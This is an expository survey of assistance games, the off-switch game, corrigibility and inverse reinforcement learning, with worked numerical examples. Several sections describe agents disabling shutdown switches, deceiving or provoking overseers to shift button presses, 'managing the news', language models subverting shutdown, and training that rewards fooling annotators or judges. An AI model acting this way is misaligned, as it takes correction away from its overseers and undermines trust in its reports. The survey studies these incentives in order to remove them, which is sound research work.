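# Assistance games and the off-switch: formal models of an AI agent that learns a human's preferences, asks her, and may be shut down

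## Fixed goals, uncertain goals and the value of information

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an agent that works for a person without knowing exactly what she wants. The person, H, knows her own preferences. The agent, R, has the job of satisfying them, and it can learn them by watching her, asking her, or leaving a decision to her. Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), using the paper's title as the model's name. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same four, adds a switch that H can press and R can disable.

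Both papers address a problem with the usual way of designing an agent, in which people write down a goal and build a machine to pursue it. A capable machine of that kind has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. The argument for this claim and the reply to it both rest on some decision theory.

### Choosing under uncertainty

Suppose R is tidying H's house and finds a box of papers that it could throw out. Throwing them out is worth +10 to H if they are clutter and −20 if they are keepsakes. R gives clutter a probability of 0.7 and keepsakes 0.3. It can also switch itself off and leave the box where it is, which is worth 0.

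The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For throwing out the box, it is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1. This is more than 0, so an agent that maximises expected utility and must decide immediately throws the box out, despite a 30% chance of destroying something H wanted to keep. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change any of the agent's choices.

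Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, traces the rule to Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in 1662 that people should maximise expected value, and to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 replaced money with an inner quantity, utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the rule an axiomatic basis in 1944. One common defence is that an agent that breaks it can lose resources for nothing. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles without ever ending up better off by his own standards. The axioms require this kind of consistency but don't specify what the agent should value.

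Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose R sees H move the box to a high shelf, which she would do with probability 0.8 if the papers were keepsakes and 0.2 if they were clutter. The products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for keepsakes and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for clutter, so the probability of keepsakes rises from 0.3 to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. Throwing out the box now has an expected utility of about −8.9, so R leaves it alone. The figures 0.8 and 0.2 are a small human model, an assumption about how H's behaviour depends on her preferences. With a different human model, R would draw a different conclusion from the same action.

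Problems that stretch over time need more structure. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that scores each step, and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. In an MDP, reward differs from utility. Russell explains in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that the reward in backgammon is zero until the game ends, while the utility of a mid-game position is a complicated quantity that accounts for every way the dice might still fall.

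In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the whole state. It receives observations that depend on the hidden part, keeps a probability distribution over that part (its belief), and updates the belief by Bayes' rule. Its policy maps beliefs to actions. The contents of the box are hidden in this way. In an assistance game, the reward parameter θ, which determines H's reward function, is also hidden from the agent.

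### Why a fixed goal is a reason to avoid shutdown

In a 1951 radio talk about machines that might outthink people, Alan Turing mentioned the possibility of "turning off the power at strategic moments". The case against relying on that remedy goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems of almost any design will tend to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present unless a designer explicitly counteracts them.

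His example is a robot whose goal is to play chess. If someone switches it off, it can't play any more chess, so even without a survival instinct, its utility function gives a very low score to an action that lets this happen and a higher score to one that prevents it. Russell's version is about a robot sent out for coffee, with the slogan "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (Russell 2019, *Provably Beneficial AI*).

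Russell turned the slogan into a small MDP during a 2019 exchange with Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The agent's only reward, worth 1, comes from fetching the coffee. A human has some probability q of switching it off on the way, but the agent can press a button that removes the human. Its expected reward is 1 − q if it doesn't press the button and 1 if it does, so pressing is better for every q above zero.

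The mathematics is sound, so any dispute is about the assumptions. If pressing the button carries a penalty c, the agent presses only when q is greater than c, so a large enough penalty would deter it when the risk of shutdown is small. The argument also assumes that the agent has such a button within reach and can work out what it does. Not every goal gives the agent a reason to press it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) concedes that "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, are exceptions, though he thinks them irrelevant to most real systems. The argument does show that a machine may resist shutdown even if nobody programs it to value its own survival, since the coffee robot has no such value and still presses the button.

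In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) considered and rejected adding terms to the utility function that penalise deception, manipulation and blocking a shutdown button. The agent would still have the underlying incentive, so the penalty would give it a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that fall outside the written definition of deception. Telling the agent that its makers meant it to maximise something other than its utility function U does not help either, because it still ranks its options by U and so counts a correction as a loss.

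*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The argument predicts this behaviour, but the behaviour does not establish that the models were maximising a fixed utility function.

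### An agent that is indifferent to its switch

Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigibility" for an agent's disposition to tolerate or assist correction by its makers. They studied the simplest case, a shutdown button, and looked for a utility function that meets five requirements. The agent should shut down when H presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent a press and no incentive to cause one. Any agents it builds should also obey the button. In all other respects, it should pursue its ordinary goal.

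Their model has three steps: R acts, H presses the button or does not, and R acts again. The obvious design uses the ordinary utility function U_N if she has not pressed and a second function U_S, which rewards shutting down, if she has. R's behaviour then depends on the size of the shutdown reward. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10, H presses with probability 0.5, and R can deceive her in a way that lowers the value of its work by 1 and cuts the probability of a press to 0.1. With a shutdown reward of 4, honest work has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 and deception has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so R deceives her. With a shutdown reward of 20, honest work has an expected utility of 15. If R can instead provoke her into pressing with probability 0.9, again lowering the value of its work by 1, its expected utility is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so it provokes her in order to be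 shut down. Soares and colleagues proved the general form of both results. In this example, a shutdown reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, because R then expects the same utility whether or not she presses.

A constant cannot keep that balance for long. If R's prospects improve, ordinary work becomes worth more than shutdown and the incentive to resist returns. Soares and colleagues therefore adapted a technique that Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed for an AI whose motives its makers do not fully know. They added to U_S a correction that depends on R's first action a:

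f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term gives R the utility it would have expected if H had not pressed, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. R's expected utility is therefore E[U_N | no press, a] whether or not H presses, so R will not give up any expected utility to change the probability of a press. If she does press, R shuts down, because f(a) is already fixed and cannot affect its second action.

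The construction meets only some of the demands. Suppose R is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines halt when the off-switch is pressed would take slightly longer. R will not take the extra time, however short it is and however badly U_S rates machinery that keeps running. Any loss under U_S reduces the subtracted term by the same amount, so R is fully compensated for destroying its own ability to shut down.

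The other failure is that, before the button is pressed, R chooses as if it were certain that no press will come. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to R if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. Suppose R can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, if the button has not been pressed, the coin must have landed heads. The expected utility given no press is therefore 10, and R builds the arm. Soares and colleagues describe this as managing the news, and note that an agent unable to reach its own button might do something destructive after bad news to make people press it.

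Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later summarized the result as making the agent, at best, indifferent. An indifferent agent has no reason to sabotage its switch or to repair a broken one. In this model, a button press only moves R from one payoff to another. R learns nothing from the press about whether its ordinary goal was any good, even though H presumably pressed the button because she had seen something wrong with that goal.

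### Russell's three principles

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people define an objective and the machine pursues it. This works if they can state the objective completely and correctly, which he thinks is very unlikely outside artificial settings such as chess. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

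In an assistance game, R maximises H's reward, does not know θ, and treats what she does as evidence about θ. R's aim stays fixed, and only its estimate of what serves that aim changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that can infer, from watching H in the morning, that she wants coffee. The robot should conclude that bringing her a cup would be good for her, not that it wants coffee itself.

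Russell finds it odd that the field took so long to reach the second principle. By his account, AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine must be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they mostly kept giving it an objective as though that were known exactly.

Soares and colleagues had already considered uncertainty about utility and doubted that it would be enough. They imagined an agent told to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers expect to stop any alarming behaviour by voicing their dissatisfaction. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist being turned off when they wanted it to stop drugging them. It is uncertain about how to produce satisfaction, but the programmers' mistake was to choose satisfaction as the goal. Under Russell's principles, the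 agent is instead uncertain about H's preferences themselves. The objection still applies, however, whenever R's prior leaves out her actual preferences.

### When uncertainty makes a difference

Uncertainty about reward changes R's behaviour only if R can learn more about θ. A policy's value is an expected sum of rewards, so averaging that value over θ gives the same result as computing it once with the average reward function. An R that will never learn more about θ therefore behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this for a game in which R first learns from H and then works alone. In the second phase, R's best policy is to act on the mean of its belief. In the box example, the average reward for throwing out the papers is +1. A robot that is unsure whether the true reward is +10 or −20, and cannot find out, acts just like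 a robot that is certain the reward is +1. Both throw the box out, and both have the same reason to disable a switch that might interrupt them.

R's situation changes if it can get evidence before it decides. Suppose R could learn for certain what the papers are. With probability 0.7 it finds that they are clutter and throws them out for +10, and with probability 0.3 it finds that they are keepsakes and leaves them for 0.

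| What R does | If clutter (0.7) | If keepsakes (0.3) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the box out at once | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learns the truth, then chooses | +10 | 0 | 7 |

The value of information is the gain in expected reward from learning something before deciding. Here it is 7 − 1 = 6, so R should be willing to give up any amount of reward below 6 to learn the truth about the box.

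Weaker evidence is worth less. If R can only watch whether H puts the box on the high shelf, it leaves the papers when she does and throws them out when she does not. The probability that she leaves the box where it is and it holds clutter is 0.56, and the probability that she leaves it there and it holds keepsakes is 0.06. Throwing the papers out therefore adds 0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 20 = 4.4 to the expected value, and leaving them adds nothing. The expected value without the observation is 1, so the observation is worth 4.4 − 1 = 3.4.

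All of this gain comes from cases where what R learns changes its choice. Throwing out the box is better than leaving it only if the probability of clutter is above 2/3, and R's estimate starts at 0.7. Evidence that could move the estimate only to 0.68 or 0.72 would have no value, since R would throw the box out either way. Free information can never have negative value in this sense, because an agent that updates correctly can still do what it would have done without it.

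H's decision whether to use the switch can be the same kind of evidence. Suppose that H knows what is in the box, that R announces its plan and waits, and that H switches R off exactly when the papers are keepsakes. If R is certain that the reward is +1, it expects to be interrupted with probability 0.3. Waiting is then worth 0.7 to it and acting at once is worth 1, so it has the same reason as the coffee robot to get rid of the switch. If R is uncertain about the reward and treats H's decision as evidence, it expects 0.7 × 10 = 7 from waiting. H presses the switch with the same probability in both cases, and the average reward for throwing out the box is the same, but only the uncertain R has a reason to keep the switch working.

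## The assistance game: a reward that only the human knows

In the box example, R could learn only from whether H pressed the switch. People who work together act many times, and each action moves the work along and shows the other person what the one acting wants. The assistance game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined in 2016 covers this longer interaction. It resembles a Markov decision process but has two actors, who share one reward function that only H fully knows.

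### The definition and one round of play

The game has the following elements:

- S is the set of world states. Both players see the current state s.
- A^H and A^R are the sets of actions open to H and to R.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) is the probability that the next state is s′ if H takes action a^H and R takes action a^R in state s.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, is the true one. It stays the same throughout the game, and only H sees it.
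- r(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward for a step. Both players receive the same amount.
- P₀(s, θ) is the prior, which gives the probability of each combination of starting state and reward parameter. Both players know it.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses cooking as an example. H wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. She cannot tell R directly which one she wants. At each step, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the dish H wants and 0 otherwise. The world state is the amount of each ingredient prepared so far, and θ is the recipe H wants.

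The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn from P₀. H sees both, while R sees only the state. At each step, the players see the current state, choose their actions at the same time and then see each other's actions. Both receive the reward, and T determines the next state. R's policy may depend on all the states and actions so far, but not on the rewards, so R cannot work out θ from them. H's policy may depend on the same history and on θ.

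An optimal policy pair gives the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, averaged over the prior. H teaches and R learns when doing so raises the reward they share, though the definition requires neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal-agent problem in economics, where an employer has to design incentives for an employee whose interests differ from the employer's. R has no interests of its own and fails H only because it does not know θ.

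### One planner in place of two players

Finding the best joint plan for several players who each see different things is extremely hard in general. Each player has to allow for everything the others might have seen, and the known algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information, and the players see the same things after the start.

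Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to replace the two players with a single coordinator that sees everything both players see but does not know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives R an action and H a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. In the kitchen, it might tell R to prepare meat and tell H to prepare tomatoes if she wants soup and do nothing if she wants a sandwich. H applies the rule to the recipe she wants. The coordinator then observes her action and updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule. If she prepared tomatoes, the probability of soup rises to 1.

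The coordinator is a single agent that cannot see θ, so it faces a POMDP. Each hidden state pairs a world state with a reward parameter, so there are |S|·|Θ| hidden states. A kitchen with 40 possible combinations of ingredients and two recipes has 80 hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for any policy pair in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same sum of rewards, so solving the POMDP solves the game.

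The proof also shows that R only has to remember its belief about θ, not the full history. An optimal policy in a POMDP depends on the history only through the current belief. R sees everything the coordinator sees and knows which rule H is following, so it has the same belief about θ as the coordinator. There is therefore an optimal policy pair in which R's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, and H's action depends only on these and on θ. With two recipes, R can summarize H's past actions with one number, the probability that she wants soup.

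This assumes that H and R can agree on their policies before H learns θ. R can interpret an action only if it knows what H would have done for every other value of θ. Suppose H could ring a bell once or twice, with no other effect. H could ring once for soup and twice for a sandwich, or the reverse, and either code would work if both players used it. If H followed one code and R the other, R would become certain of the wrong recipe. The theorem shows how well a perfectly coordinated pair can do, but not how two players who have never met could arrive at the same code. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow her half of the plan, and they leave this problem to later work.

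### Paperclips and staples

The same paper gives an example small enough to solve by hand. H needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1. R considers every value of θ equally likely. H goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. R watches, and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

If H were working alone, she would compare rewards of 2θ for two paperclips, 2(1 − θ) for two staples and θ + (1 − θ) = 1 for one of each. Two staples are best when θ is below 0.5, and two paperclips are best when it is above. At 0.5, all three options are worth 1, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have her make one of each. They call this policy demonstration by expert, because H does the task as well as she can without considering what R will learn.

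R's best reply to an expert depends on its average estimate of θ. If she makes two staples, θ must be below 0.5 and averages 0.25. Making 90 staples is then worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 on average, while making 50 of each is worth 50, so R makes 90 staples. If she makes two paperclips, R makes 90 paperclips for the same reason. If she makes one of each, θ must be exactly 0.5. Making 90 of one kind would then be worth 45, so R makes 50 of each.

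Suppose that H knows R will reply in this way. Each of her options now has a value that includes what R makes afterwards:

- Two staples lead to 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ).
- One of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51.
- Two paperclips lead to 2θ + 90θ = 92θ.

Making one of each is better than making two staples when 51 is greater than 92(1 − θ), or when θ is greater than 41/92 (about 0.446). It is better than making two paperclips when θ is less than 51/92 (about 0.554). Between these values, H should make one of each, although her own two items would be worth more if they were the same kind.

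At θ = 0.49, for example, an expert makes two staples for a reward of 1.02. R then makes 90 staples worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If H instead makes one paperclip and one staple, she earns only 1, but R then makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. Her own reward is 0.02 lower than the expert's, but the total is 4.08 higher.

R has no reason to change its replies once H behaves like this, so each player's policy is the best reply to the other's. If H chooses one of each, R can now infer that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. The average of θ over that range is still 0.5, so 50 of each is still R's best choice.

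Teaching adds little on average in this example. Over all values of θ, the pair's expected reward is 69 if H acts as an expert and about 69.3 if she teaches, because the two policies differ for only about 11% of the values. A badly chosen signal can give a lower reward than acting as an expert. If H made one of each whenever θ was between 1/3 and 2/3, the expected reward would be about 68.1.

Still, the example proves that expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach, even when the learner expects an expert. Many methods for learning from demonstrations assume an expert demonstrator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers of these methods should expect experienced users to break this assumption.

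The effect also appeared in a simulation of a robot on a grid. H steers for the first half of the game, and R steers for the second, starting from a random place. An expert goes straight to the square with the highest reward and stays there, so R learns where that square is and little else. A teacher visits each area of high reward. Over 500 randomly drawn values of θ, R lost less reward after the teaching demonstrations than after the expert ones. H was an algorithm in these trials, so they show how a person ought to teach a robot of this kind, but not whether people teach that way.

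In the optimal policy pair for Malik and colleagues' kitchen, H also teaches R which dish she wants. R begins with meat, which both dishes need. H prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but if she prepared bread or meat, R couldn't tell which dish she wanted, because both dishes could use them. The optimal pair made the right dish every time, while a pair in which H acted as if she were alone failed in up to half of the games.

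Teaching also compensated for H's mistakes. In a version with four recipes, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time when H taught, even if her choices were noisy. When she acted as if alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if her choices were noisy. A small pilot study, which Malik and colleagues call very preliminary, suggested that people do teach this way when they work with a robot.

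### Learning a reward first, or assisting throughout

Watching an expert and then acting on what was learned is an example of reward learning, in which R estimates θ from evidence and then maximises the estimated reward. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that H does better if R learns and acts within a single game.

In an assistance game, R can still choose to learn first and act later, so the best assistant does at least as well as a reward learner with the same prior and the same human model. The kitchen example shows how it can do better. Suppose the players have only two turns. Soup takes four units of ingredients, so both players have to contribute in both turns. If R spends the first turn watching, they can prepare at most three units, too few for soup. An assistant prepares meat in the first turn while learning the recipe from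 H's move. It can act before it knows θ because some actions are good for every θ that it still considers possible.

Maximising an estimated reward alone can also produce poor behaviour. In Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, R arrives in a place where H has been living and infers her preferences from how she has arranged it. This works well for learning what R should leave alone, such as a vase that she has taken care not to break. But since H has already arranged the place to suit herself, the inferred reward strongly favours keeping everything as it is, and R would do almost nothing if it maximised that reward. Shah therefore has R maximise a reward that only H knows. R gets its prior over that reward from the state of the place and updates it as it interacts with her.

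A practical advantage of reward learning is that people can examine and test the reward function it produces before any agent maximises it. An assistant, by contrast, computes its estimate of θ and its behaviour together. This computation also needs a model of how H will respond to everything R might do, because R plans around her future actions.

The usual training of language models is a form of reward learning. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages. Developers first train a model to predict text and then to imitate answers written by people. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. The annotators give feedback but do not work on a task with the model, as a player in an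 assistance game would. The responses they compare usually differ only in the last message of a conversation.

Laidlaw and colleagues draw two criticisms from this. The first is that a response can score well by fooling an annotator, so training can reward deception. The second is that each response has to score well by itself, so the model has little reason to ask a question now to give a better answer later. A model trained this way may still ask questions if annotators like them. In an assistance game, R would have a reason to ask whenever the answer was worth more than the delay.

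The computer scientist Lawrence Chan worked on assistance games at Berkeley from 2017. In *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, he describes current practice as a much cruder form of what the theory proposed, in which the human does not act alongside the AI and her uncertainty about her own preferences is not explicitly modeled. He thinks assistance games never caught on because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings.

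### How large a game can be solved

The reduction to a POMDP keeps the number of hidden states small but gives the coordinator a very large number of actions. Each one pairs an action for R with a rule that assigns H an action for every θ in Θ, so there are |A^H|^|Θ|·|A^R| in total. In a kitchen with three ingredients, each player has four actions, counting doing nothing. The coordinator then has 4² × 4 = 64 actions with two recipes and 4⁶ × 4 = 16,384 with six.

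Malik and colleagues removed the rules from the search. Their method works backwards from the end of the game and builds up plans for R. A plan σ consists of an action a^R for now and a function v that picks R's next plan according to what H does. Since H knows θ, she knows the full hidden state x, and once R's plan is fixed, she can calculate what each of her own actions would lead to. The planner does the same calculation and assumes that she takes the best one:

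α_σ(x) = r(x) + γ · max over a^H of Σ_x′ T(x, a^H, a^R, x′) · α_v(a^H)(x′)

Here α_σ(x) is the value of plan σ in hidden state x, and the sum runs over the possible next states x′. The formula is a version of the Bellman update, the standard step by which planners calculate a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. The maximum replaces the search over rules, so the planner chooses among only |A^R| actions. The result is still optimal because the maximum discards only actions that would be worse for H given R's plan.

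In a kitchen with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. The planner can also allow for an H who makes mistakes by replacing the maximum with a probability for each of H's actions that depends on how good the action is.

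This approach still relies on calculating values for explicitly listed beliefs or sampling many possible futures, and the games that researchers solved over the next few years remained small. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier work generally had around ten or fewer possible values of θ, while their own game has more than 10^400. In it, R helps H build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. θ is the house plan, which only H can see. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each player has over 20,000 possible actions. Placing or breaking a block earns +1 if it brings the grid closer to the plan and −1 if it does not.

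Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of how H plays and looked for R's best response to it, rather than for an optimal pair of policies. Shah and colleagues had shown that this problem is also a POMDP, with H as part of R's environment. Fixing the model of H avoids having to coordinate the two policies in advance, but H no longer adapts her teaching to R.

Laidlaw and colleagues began with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. Basic PPO produced an assistant that built none of the house. Early in training, R knows nothing about the plan, so most of the blocks it places are wrong, and it learns to place almost none. Rewarding R only for its own blocks helped slightly. However, they warn that this change could be dangerous, because R could then gain by stopping H from placing blocks and placing them itself.

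AssistanceZero separates working out what H wants from deciding what to do. It is based on AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. Such a search requires the result and reward of each move, and in an assistance game both depend on θ. The AssistanceZero network therefore also predicts, from the history of play, the type of block H wants in each cell and her next action. The search uses these predictions to estimate how well each of R's actions would turn out.

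Laidlaw and colleagues also trained assistants with methods that resemble the early stages of language-model training. They trained a network to predict a simulated human's actions in 10,000 games, without showing it the plans, and then trained it further to imitate an expert human assistant (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The table shows results with two simulated humans on houses the assistants had not seen in training. The slower one imitates recorded players, while the faster one combines imitation with search and builds at about the speed of real people.

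| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | H's building actions | Share built by R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Slower | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Slower | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Faster | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Faster | Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Faster | Prediction and SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Faster | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

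AssistanceZero did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during the game.

They then had real people build the same house alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the helpfulness of the SFT assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Many noticed that it learned from corrections. After a participant broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would break the others itself.

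The results show that R can act usefully even when θ has far too many possible values to list. They are weaker evidence that assistance games work better than the methods used to train language models. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF, because a single step to the left or right is hard to judge on its own. The SFT assistant learned to imitate the expert from only nine recorded games, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated human and be scored against that human's plan.

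None of this work explains how H and R could come to coordinate without a plan or a fixed human model. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this question in a game repeated many times. In each round, H sees a new θ and acts, and R sees her action and responds. Unlike in the original game, R then finds out what reward they received. H uses the values of θ so far to compute a joint plan and follows her half of it. R does not know the plan and has to find a good response to each of her actions by trial and error, which it can do because she rarely changes the plan.

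H and R are guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed policy pair would have earned over the same rounds. Their average reward can fall short of this level, and reducing the possible shortfall to a tenth of its size can take about 10,000 times as many rounds. If H and R agree at the start on how to translate sequences of her actions into policies for R, about 100 times as many rounds are enough.

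Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction higher than 63% in every such game, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. Particular games may be much easier, but the 63% guarantee depends on H following a demanding algorithm, which a real person would not do.

### Assistance games for language models

No published work up to October 2026 appears to have trained a language model by solving an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how it might be done. The actions would be the messages in a conversation, and θ would be a description of the user's task, drawn from a large collection. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the assistant would not see the description, it would have a reason to ask about anything the user had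 left unclear. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests, some of them unknown to the user. The assistant would then be rewarded for fixing bugs that she had not noticed.

In this design, the assistant could still earn reward by deceiving the judge, though not by deceiving the simulated user. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that the incentive to deceive would be weaker, since the judge would be as capable as the assistant and would know the task. The assistant would also learn to help the simulated user, so it would help real people only to the extent that they behave like her. In their Minecraft experiments, simulated players trained purely to earn reward predicted people's behavior poorly, and the best assistants came from models that combined search with imitation of human players.

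*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) introduces Empower, a method that trains a coding assistant to maximise the user's empowerment, meaning her ability to bring about the changes she wants, and to step back when there is an important decision to make. The method uses existing text and needs no human ratings. In an 18-person study, participants preferred the assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often, although it made 38% fewer of them. Such an assistant leaves H more of the choices without having to estimate θ, whereas R in an assistance game steps back only when its beliefs about θ give it a reason to.

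## Inferring preferences from behaviour

In an assistance game, R needs a rule for forming beliefs about θ from H's behaviour. Researchers studied such rules well before anyone built them into a game. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a person's reward function from her policy, or from a sample of her actions. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible.

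Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the first formal statement of the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. They compare it with revealed preference in economics, which treats a person's choices as evidence of what she prefers. They point out that how accurate the inferred reward function must be depends on its use. If the aim is a machine that copies a driver's skill, any reward function that makes the machine drive well is good enough. But R has to find out what H wants, because it will act on its estimate in situations where she has never acted.

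### The noisily rational human

If R assumed that H always picks the best option, a single slip on her part would make it rule out her true preferences. Most work on IRL therefore allows for error. The usual assumption is that H is noisily rational: she chooses better options more often than worse ones, and her errors become rarer as they become costlier. In symbols,

P(a | s, θ) = exp(Q(s, a; θ)/β) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′; θ)/β)

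Here Q(s, a; θ) is the expected sum of discounted rewards to H from taking action a in state s and from everything after it. The denominator sums over all the actions she could take, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Papers differ over what H does after the first action. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) assumes that she acts perfectly from the next step on, while *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) assumes that she goes on making errors of the same kind.

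The number β sets the amount of noise in H's choices. She is about 2.7 times as likely to choose one option as another if it is worth β more, and about 7.4 times as likely if it is worth 2β more. When β is close to zero, she almost always picks the best option, and when β is very large, she chooses nearly at random. Many papers multiply the value by β instead of dividing by it, so in those papers a higher β means a more rational human.

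Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a reason to prefer this formula to others that also make an error less likely the more reward H loses by it. Suppose R knows only that the average reward from H's choices is within some margin of the best possible. Of all the choice probabilities consistent with this, those given by the formula are the most spread out, so they add the fewest assumptions to what R knows.

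Suppose that in the box example, R sees H deal with a similar box instead of moving the papers to a high shelf. She can keep this box or throw it out. If papers of this kind are keepsakes, keeping the box is worth 10 more to her than throwing it out, and if they are clutter, it is worth 10 less. With β = 7.2, she keeps the box with probability 0.8 if the papers are keepsakes and 0.2 if they are clutter.

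She keeps it. The probabilities are the same as for the high shelf, so the probability of clutter again falls from 0.70 to 0.37, and throwing out R's own box is worth about −8.9. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | H keeps the box if keepsakes | H keeps the box if clutter | R's probability of clutter afterwards | Expected reward for throwing out R's box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −19.5 |
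| 7.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.37 | −8.9 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.59 | −2.4 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.4 |

With β = 100, R learns so little from H's choice that it still throws out the papers. If R assumes β = 2 but H chooses almost at random, R becomes nearly certain of her preferences on hardly any evidence.

R combines several observations by multiplying their likelihoods. If H keeps two such boxes and her errors are independent, the likelihoods with β = 7.2 are 0.64 and 0.04, and the probability of clutter falls to 0.13. If her errors are not independent, for instance because she was in a hurry both times, multiplying makes R too confident.

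### Behaviour as a choice from a set of options

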